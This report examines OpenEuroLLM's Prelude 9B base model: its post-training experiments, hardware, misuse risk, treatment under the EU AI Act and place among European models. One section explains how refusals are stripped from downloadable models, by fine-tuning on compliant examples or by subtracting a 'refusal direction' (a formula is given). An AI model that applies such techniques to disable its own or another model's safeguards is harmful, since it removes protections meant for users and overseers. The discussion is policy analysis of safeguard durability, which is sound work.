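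In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Zhou, 2026) lists the key pieces of the original ChatGPT recipe as supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and the reinforcement learning method PPO. The reward model is a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace it with a program that checks the result, so the model can find solutions that were not in its training examples.

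Developers train a model to refuse requests through the same steps. They add requests it should decline to the training data, paired with suitable replies, and rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

### The project's post-training experiments

Most open instruction data is in English, so the project has again turned to translation. On Hugging Face, OpenEuroLLM lists translated versions of Dolci, the post-training data for Ai2's Olmo 3, with 5.44 million rows of instructions and 3.26 million rows of preferences. It also lists two versions of Olmo 3 7B trained on translated Dolci data, labelled "25EN" and "75EN", presumably for the percentage of English, and a 75EN version of one of the project's own 9-billion-parameter test models. Comparing the two Olmo versions could show how much of the instruction data should be in English, but the listing includes no results.

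The most detailed record of post-training on Prelude itself is birgermoell's model card for the fine-tuned 256k model that found passphrases in long texts. The card describes the model as the first stage of an OpenEuroLLM post-training experiment. According to a copy of the card on the hosting service Friendli, the data consisted of 1,332,196 examples: 920,552 from Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 collection; 161,644 from EuroBlocks, the EuroLLM project's synthetic instruction data; and 250,000 reasoning examples.

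Training ran for 3,000 steps of 128 sequences, each with up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of at most 1.57 billion tokens. It covered about 60% of the examples and took 14 hours and 36 minutes on four servers of the LUMI supercomputer. By the end, the model's top prediction for the next token was correct 78% of the time.

The model then took a multilingual development test with 1,368 questions.

| Part of the test | Score |
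|---|---|
| Following instructions | 63.2% |
| Answering from a given text | 58.6% |
| Reasoning and mathematics | 5.9% |
| Whole test | 23.2% |

The gap between the first and third rows fits Rijo's point about imitation. The model learned the form of an assistant's answers within a day, but its reasoning hardly worked, despite the 250,000 reasoning examples. On 24 Swedish prompts, it nearly always answered in Swedish, but a manual review found errors in facts, arithmetic and grammar. According to the card, the training data may also contain translationese. These results don't predict how the official assistant will perform, because birgermoell used an early checkpoint and reported the scores before the preference stage.

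The project has also fine-tuned a competing model, Qwen3.5 9B, on a mix of Dolci and EuroBlocks data. In *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT*, birgermoell reports that this measurably improved the model's instruction following and reasoning in European languages while preserving its English. Training Prelude on the same data would show how much of the difference between the two resulting assistants comes from their base models.

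The consortium has a tool for comparing assistants called JudgeArena, which is linked in its announcement. Its name suggests that it uses a common method, in which a language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Such judges often favour longer answers. They also often favour whichever answer comes first, so testers usually run each comparison twice with the order reversed. With 400 prompts, two equally good models can easily end up at 54% to 46% by chance. In the experiments on translated training text, a language-model judge and human readers disagreed about which models wrote more fluently, so speakers of each language should check at least some of JudgeArena's verdicts.

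In early December 2026, the official assistant, prelude-instruct, was still marked as a work in progress. OpenEuroLLM hasn't said which data or methods it is using for it, so the experiments above show only what the project has tried.

### Hardware for running and adapting Prelude

Prelude works with the standard programs Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. The main requirement is memory.

| Task | Memory before intermediate results | Suitable hardware |
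|---|---|---|
| Running the published model | 18.2 GB, plus 0.6 GB per 4,096 tokens of text | One 24 GB graphics card |
| Running it with the layers compressed to 4 bits | About 8 GB, plus the same for text | One 12 GB card |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | About 19 GB | One 48 GB card |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | About 164 GB | Four 80 GB GPUs |

On a 24-gigabyte card, the model leaves room for a text of roughly 40,000 tokens, though the software's working memory reduces that. The card has to read about 16 gigabytes of parameters to write one token, so a card that reads a terabyte per second can produce at most about 60 tokens per second. Processing is much slower for very long texts. In birgermoell's tests, answering a single question about a 262,000-token text took around 269 seconds on eight of LUMI's GPU dies (each GPU has two), though the software wasn't set up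 for speed.

Compression stores each parameter in the layers in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The 8-gigabyte figure is for a version with uncompressed embedding tables, which take up more than half of that memory. People whose graphics cards have little memory often download copies that someone else has compressed. Cornelißen advises checking copies from unknown accounts before loading them, because manipulated files in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, had recently appeared on Hugging Face.

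LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged. For each large matrix, the software trains two narrow ones and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while two matrices of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096 have 131,072 in total. Applying LoRA to every matrix in Prelude's layers gives 43.6 million trainable parameters, about 0.5% of the model. Because Prelude's vocabulary is large, the scores for a single text of 4,096 tokens take up another 4.3 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte card would therefore need shorter texts or a compressed model.

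LoRA is usually enough to teach a format, a tone or a narrow task such as sorting letters by subject. Teaching the model a language it handles poorly takes much more text and normally requires training all the parameters.

### What an unaligned model adds to misuse

Prelude is a base model with no refusals to get around, so anyone can prompt it to continue a phishing email or a racist pamphlet. But it probably adds little to what a malicious user could already do. Qwen3.5 9B is the same size, is also free to download and comes in a version that reasons before answering. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek V3.1, can be downloaded too. Someone looking for help with malware or dangerous chemistry would do better with one of these, even if they had to remove its refusals first.

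The most likely exception is text in smaller European languages. A base model imitates forum posts, letters and news items without an assistant's typical style, and fluent Latvian or Slovenian could make fraud more convincing. But EuroLLM, TildeOpen and Google's Gemma models also write these languages, so Prelude helps fraudsters slightly at most.

Accidental harm seems more likely than deliberate misuse. A developer who uses the base model as a chatbot will get invented facts in fluent prose, and sometimes abusive text or personal details from web pages. Post-training reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. The tests named in OpenEuroLLM's announcement don't cover safety, and birgermoell's card lists no completed safety evaluation. OpenEuroLLM's home page lists AI safety among the evaluations the project wants to extend.

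### Why refusals don't last in downloadable models

The promised assistant will presumably refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads its parameters can undo that, most simply by fine-tuning the model further on examples in which it complies. Post-training adds refusal to what the model already knows, and a short period of further training can change that behavior while leaving the knowledge in place.

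Another way needs no training. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, subtracting its share from every internal vector x mostly stops the refusals:

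x ← x − (x · r) × r

A company that runs its model on its own servers can prevent such changes and block users. The consortium can't do either once people have copied the files. It is even easier to build an assistant without refusals from Prelude's base model, which remains public.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the pre-training text. Deep Ignorance, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, not much smaller than Prelude. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of terms, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to drop.

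The filtered models knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered model but did as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after pre-training. Those safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

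However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what the training had left out. They also trained on about 550 billion tokens, while Prelude trained on 18 times as many. A larger collection gives a filter more chances to miss something, and the study doesn't show how much that matters.

OpenEuroLLM doesn't report any filtering of this kind for Prelude. It describes the model as not "safety-filtered", and the selection steps known for its main sources check for clear writing, correct language labels and duplicates. These steps could favour a well-written paper on dangerous viruses. Prelude's users can't add this safeguard afterwards, because the text has to be filtered before the model learns from it. The consortium could still filter any text it hasn't yet used to train the project's larger models, where the risks are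 greater.

### Prelude under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training computation above 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many different tasks. The AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP have capabilities that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the Union as a whole. The 10²⁵ threshold remained after the Act's recent revision, according to the legal text as of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

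Prelude's training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, by the formula the Commission recommends for dense models. That is more than five times the lower threshold and about an eighteenth of the upper one. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and an error of that size would not move Prelude across either threshold.

Computation used to make public synthetic data doesn't count toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which excludes the work on MultiSynt/MT. Including it would bring the total to only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the 3.1 million GPU-hours behind the Tower+ translations had all run at the full speed of Leonardo's chips. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but Prelude's are far weaker.

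The Act may not cover Prelude at all. The definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and supplying a model, whether paid or free, counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". The consortium, which consists mostly of public institutions, calls Prelude experimental. However, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository for download, and Prelude's licence allows commercial use. The consortium has published the required training-data summary, so it seems to assume that the Act applies.

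### What the open-source exemption leaves

The Act exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk level from some duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it must be public. The provider can't charge for access, though it may sell optional support. Prelude appears to meet all these conditions.

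| Duty | Does it apply to Prelude? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No, open-source exemption |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No, open-source exemption |
| A representative in the EU | No, only for providers outside the EU |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes |
| Assessing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | No, only for systemic-risk models |

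The Commission keeps the two remaining duties because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what a model was trained on or how its makers dealt with copyright. Prelude's published data already shows much of what the model was trained on.

The copyright policy is harder because the provider must identify and respect owners' reservations against text and data mining. The consortium took its text from existing collections, some with pages crawled as early as 2012. It could comply by checking those collections against current objections, as the Apertus developers did, but that would take a lot of work. The Act requires a provider to have a policy but not to publish it, and OpenEuroLLM's announcement doesn't describe one.

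The summary must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the form covers the provider, the model, the types and amounts of data, and the sources, such as public datasets, licensed data and scraped web pages. Prelude's summary should also include the annealing phase, because the form applies to all training content.

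The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

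### Who counts as the provider

The duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. For a consortium, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, so it is the most likely provider. Whether the consortium could be the provider instead depends partly on whether it can hold legal duties as a body, which many research consortia can't.

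The training-data summary should identify the provider, since the provider's name is the first field on the form. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) names itself as the provider of Apertus 1.5 and covers two base models and two assistants in one document. OpenEuroLLM could also use one document, adding the instruction data to Prelude's summary when the assistant is released.

Someone who fine-tunes Prelude becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Under the Commission's test, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Prelude, the limit is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or around 3.3 trillion tokens of further training of the whole model.

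| Modification | Tokens | Share of original computation | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| birgermoell's supervised fine-tuning | 1.57 billion | 0.016% | No |
| A new annealing phase of the original length | 2 trillion | 20% | No |
| Further training on as much text as EuroLLM-22B used | 4 trillion | 40% | Yes |

The second case is close enough to the limit to need care. A team that starts from the pre-anneal version might have to compare its work with the 8 trillion tokens used to train that version. This would raise the share to 25%, still below the limit. The test is only indicative, so a smaller change that greatly extended the model's abilities could also count.

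Even above the limit, the new provider's duties, such as summarizing the added data, cover only the modification. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider.

That relief covers only the model, so a company that builds Prelude into a system for screening job applications must still follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems, however little it trained the model. The open-source exemption also means the consortium doesn't owe that company tailored documentation, so the company would have to rely on the model card, the published data and its own tests.

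## What the model adds to European AI

The case for publicly funded European models is that public administrations, companies and speakers of smaller languages shouldn't depend wholly on American and Chinese models. Prelude gives them a model they can keep, inspect and change. However, its makers relied on American chips, software and data, and several older European models already offer much of the same. Prelude also can't replace the strongest commercial systems.

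### The argument for independence

At the project's launch, Charles University quoted Hajič as saying that open models would help European companies compete and public bodies provide better services. Sarlin said in TNW's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025) that a bank or healthcare company needs models "that they can control and own".

One worry is that foreign providers could withdraw access to their models. The University of Edinburgh, a partner in EuroLLM, lists "uncertain availability" as a risk of relying on companies such as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Wolfgang Nejdl, a German computer scientist, says in L3S's *Soofi Enters Testing Phase with Its Language Model* that Europe can no longer take access to powerful AI for granted.

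The main advantage of a European model is that European funders can decide whether it has a successor. Prelude's knowledge ends in 2025, so without successors it will become less useful every year. Both Prelude and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B can run on a user's own server, where nobody else can switch them off. A town hall could therefore keep using Qwen even if Alibaba left Europe, but Alibaba could stop publishing new versions.

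Another argument for Prelude 9B is control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* lists local hosting, independent auditing and modification as benefits of open-source technology. Qwen can also be hosted locally and modified, but outsiders can't search its training data, which limits independent auditing. Hajič told Meyer (*AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*, 2025) that openness would be essential for uses the AI Act classes as high-risk, because they require so much reporting.

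Hajič also told Meyer that the project was trying to comply with European data protection law by deleting people's names from the text, though the automated process might miss some. OpenEuroLLM doesn't mention this step in its announcement of Prelude.

The argument about languages was stronger when the project began. Yasser Jadidi of Aleph Alpha told Meyer that the focus on English put other languages at a disadvantage. For Sarlin, it was "first and foremost a commercial question" of whether companies could use a model to build services in languages such as Albanian or Finnish. By December 2026, Qwen3.5 9B had about the same multilingual average as Prelude, so good average results no longer required a European developer.

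Models can do badly in languages that their developers leave out. Icelandic isn't among the 35 languages of EuroLLM-22B. The model card *TildeOpen 30b* reports that a preview version of EuroLLM-22B averaged 82.5% over 24 languages on the Belebele reading test, but got only 54.3% in Icelandic. Tilde's own model, which includes Icelandic, got 85.7%. Iceland has only about 400,000 people, so companies have little commercial reason to close this gap. Prelude's training data includes Icelandic, and its Belebele score in that language would show how much this helped.

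### European and foreign ingredients

Europeans trained Prelude, but much of what they used came from elsewhere.

| Ingredient | European part | Foreign part |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | Leonardo, supplied by the French company Bull and run by Cineca | Nvidia's GPUs and Intel's processors |
| Staff | Researchers at 20 European partners | AMD, the American owner of co-lead AMD Silo AI |
| Network | The parameters | The Qwen 3 layout |
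| Tokenizer | The vocabulary | SentencePiece, Google's software for building tokenizers |
| Data | HPLT 3.0 and the translation work for MultiSynt/MT | Most of the English text, including the originals that MultiSynt translated |
| Software | The run's settings and the testing tools | Megatron, Nvidia's training software |
| Distribution | None | Hugging Face and GitHub, both based in the United States |

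Most of the foreign parts matter little now that the parameters are public. The Qwen 3 layout is a description of calculations, which Alibaba can't take back. If Nvidia stopped developing Megatron, the project could keep using its existing copy. If Hugging Face removed Prelude, anyone with a copy could publish it elsewhere under the Apache licence. The training logs are more at risk, because they are on servers run by the American company Weights & Biases and may not have been copied as widely.

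Europe still depends on American hardware, since nearly all the chips suitable for running Prelude are designed in the US. An export ban wouldn't disable the cards that European companies already own, but it would make it hard to serve more users or train a successor. When OpenEuroLLM received computing time on LUMI, Sarlin said that the machine's AMD chips added "diversity" and resilience. They reduce dependence on Nvidia, but AMD is also American, and it owns the company that Sarlin co-founded.

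OpenEuroLLM reported in March 2026 that it had spent part of its first year building software that works on different European supercomputers. This has reduced the project's dependence on any one machine. European chips for running models may come from Axelera, a company that the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists alongside OpenEuroLLM.

English text is the only foreign input with a lasting effect on what the model knows. Prelude can run on different hardware, but its knowledge comes largely from pages that American organisations selected. Translation spreads this influence to other languages. The translation models also carry some foreign influence, because the 9-billion-parameter Tower+ model was built on Google's Gemma 2 and the 72-billion-parameter one on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. More native text would reduce this dependence, but a European chip would not.

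### Five other European models

European developers had released at least five large multilingual or bilingual models before Prelude. These include Apertus from Switzerland, ALIA-40b from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Soofi S from a German consortium.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Languages | Published besides the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIA-40b | 2025 | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 35 | Training code |
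| Apertus | September 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1,811 | Data, code and checkpoints |
| TildeOpen 30B | September 2025 | 31 billion | 2 trillion | 34 | Description of the training |
| EuroLLM-22B | December 2025 | 23 billion | 4 trillion | 35 | Multilingual web data, instruction data and code |
| Soofi S | July 2026 | 32 billion, 3.2 billion used per token | 27 trillion | Mainly English and German | Data and documentation |
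| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 36 | Data except for the annealing phase, code, logs and checkpoints |

Soofi S took about 5.2 × 10²³ operations to train, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. That is almost the same as Prelude and EuroLLM-22B. The larger version of Apertus took more than eleven times as many operations as Prelude. Prelude is neither the largest European model nor the one trained with the most computation.

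Prelude adds little in language coverage. Seven of its languages are missing from EuroLLM-22B: Albanian, Basque, Bosnian, Georgian, Icelandic, Macedonian and Serbian. TildeOpen covers all of these except Basque and Georgian, and Prelude's tokenizer handles Georgian badly. TildeOpen may also be a better starting point for some smaller languages, because its developers sampled all languages equally in the first and last phases of training.

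Prelude's practical advantages over EuroLLM-22B are its longer context and smaller size. It fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, while EuroLLM-22B's parameters alone take up about 45 gigabytes. For now, anyone who wants a ready-made assistant is better off with EuroLLM-22B or Apertus.

Prelude 9B's main contribution is probably its training record. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* notes that EuroLLM-22B's technical report describes the pre-training datasets and their versions. OpenEuroLLM's record goes further, with token counts, logs and regular checkpoints, so a team planning the next European model can see much more of how Prelude 9B developed.

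Soofi S is also unusually open. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes its training data, methods and parameters as publicly accessible. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), the model did better than Apertus 70B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on German, English and programming tests. These scores should be treated with caution because the model's makers documented a contamination incident in a revised report in July 2026. Soofi S is aimed at industrial use and doesn't try to serve all EU languages.

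### Too many partners and too little money

OpenEuroLLM drew criticism from the start. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that its 20 participants could have diverging priorities, that EU-funded projects "don't tend to move fast" and that its budget was "a pittance" compared with American investments.

Jadidi replied that open-source projects often have many participants and that a large number of contributors could be "not a hindrance but an opportunity". Hajič was more guarded a year later in OpenEuroLLM's first-year report, where he called building a model in a large consortium "a challenging task" and thanked "especially the core partners". This suggests that some partners did much more of the work than others.

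The number of partners doesn't seem to be the main cause of delay, because Soofi S also came from a consortium. Soofi's *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that training took only seven weeks, from 24 March to 13 May 2026, on up to 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs at Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich, though Ermisch gives up to 1,024 GPUs. OpenEuroLLM had to apply for time on public supercomputers with older chips.

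The European Commission's announcement, reproduced by AIwire (2025), puts OpenEuroLLM's total budget at €37.4 million. The EU contributes €20.65 million of this, or 55%, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform. Sarlin told TNW the total was €52 million. Neither the announcement nor TNW explains the difference, which may come from counting the partners' own contributions differently.

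Divided equally, €37.4 million would give each partner about €620,000 a year for three years, enough for perhaps six to eight researchers. Meyer compared the total with the first stage of Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres. At $100 billion, that stage is about 2,600 times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Stargate pays for buildings and chips, while OpenEuroLLM gets its computing time separately.

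Sarlin told TNW that this computing time might be worth more than the budget. The project has reported grants of about 14.5 million GPU-hours. To exceed €52 million, each hour would have to be worth about €3.60, which seems high for the older chips in Leonardo. But even at a much lower price, the computing time would add substantially to the project's resources.

Most of OpenEuroLLM's participants had already worked on HPLT, a project with a budget of €6 million. After ChatGPT appeared, HPLT's organisers switched from building models to collecting the data that OpenEuroLLM now uses.

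The consortium itself stresses its shortage of computing power. In March 2026, three months after the project received its largest grant, Hajič said challenges remained, "especially in securing more compute for creating the final models". OpenEuroLLM added in the same report that it would need computing time beyond that grant.

### A late release

The organisers had told Meyer that they might be able to deliver an intermediate model within a year. OpenEuroLLM published small reference models in that time, but Prelude took 22 months. Hajič seems to have expected criticism about the timing. Sedlák links to an earlier Lupa.cz interview in whose headline Hajič says that it is late and everything takes time in the EU, but the project will manage.

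The delay also affected LLMs4EU, a separate EU-funded project that was supposed to adapt OpenEuroLLM's base model to practical uses. OpenAIRE's *LLMs4Europe Launches* (2025) describes more than 70 partners working on models for energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. The partners started about 20 months before Prelude was ready, so they presumably had to begin with other models.

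By the time Prelude was released, European developers already had EuroLLM-22B and Apertus, which are open models with assistant versions. Prelude would have had less competition if it had come out in early 2026. The delay matters less for research, because few multilingual models have comparable checkpoints.

### Duplicated projects

Public support is still spread across several projects, although Sarlin presented OpenEuroLLM to TNW as "one focused effort, rather than having many small, fragmented projects". The EU also gave computing time to EuroLLM and TildeOpen, and EuroLLM received another 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, one of the four machines that OpenEuroLLM uses. In November 2026, the French cloud company OVHcloud presented its first in-house model, for which it had received public computing time worth €7 million, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with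 launch of first in-house LLM*.

This duplication takes considerable computation. Prelude, EuroLLM-22B and Soofi S together used enough to train one model with about 27 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been stronger than Prelude, but a poor fit for some of the other projects' aims. Soofi S, for example, deliberately concentrates on two languages.

The projects do share some of their work, such as MultiSynt/MT, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which made ALIA-40b, is an OpenEuroLLM partner. Maximilian Idahl, who led the paper on MultiSynt/MT, also co-wrote the Soofi S report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). Separate training runs also let developers compare approaches, but only if the teams publish enough detail and test their models in the same way. Prelude's open record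 makes its share of the duplicated work easier to justify.

### The distance to the strongest systems

The strongest systems of December 2026, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can carry out long software projects, search the web and operate other programs. Prelude can do none of this and doesn't yet reliably answer questions. Post-training will reduce the gap, but a nine-billion-parameter model has much less capacity for knowledge and complex reasoning than the largest models.

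When the project began, Sarlin told TNW that it "isn't about creating a general purpose chatbot" but about infrastructure that European companies can build on. This is reasonable for narrow tasks. An Estonian tax office could fine-tune Prelude to sort letters by subject on its own computer, without sending confidential text to anyone. A frontier system might do the job slightly better, but the office wouldn't need its other abilities.

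Organisations that need help with difficult programming, research or legal analysis would still depend on American services, which a small open model like Prelude won't replace for this work. If these organisations lost access, Prelude could take over only the simplest tasks.

The European Commission has a separate project for larger models. Its June 2026 announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, said that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open model covering the 24 official EU languages. The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as Prelude. EUROPA is thus a more direct attempt to match the strongest systems, but it overlaps with OpenEuroLLM's aim of building flagship models for the same languages.

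### The 32-billion-parameter successor

OpenEuroLLM is already training its next large model, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and says the work is at an early stage. The project's page for Prelude gives no training length or release date for the larger model.

The consortium hasn't announced a separate amount of computing time for this model either. In March 2026 it planned to use its grant of over 10 million GPU-hours, which also has to cover experiments and other models.

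If the new model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, as Prelude was, the run will take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speeds assumed for Prelude, this would take 2.7 to 4.3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo's chips, or roughly 110 to 175 days on 1,024 GPUs. The grant could cover one such run, but a failed attempt or a much longer run would use up much of the rest. Jupiter's newer chips would need fewer hours.

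The result would be close in size to TildeOpen and should be considerably more capable than Prelude, but more expensive to use. Its parameters would take up 64 gigabytes uncompressed, too much for an ordinary graphics card. Prelude could therefore remain the more practical choice for small organisations even after its successor appears.
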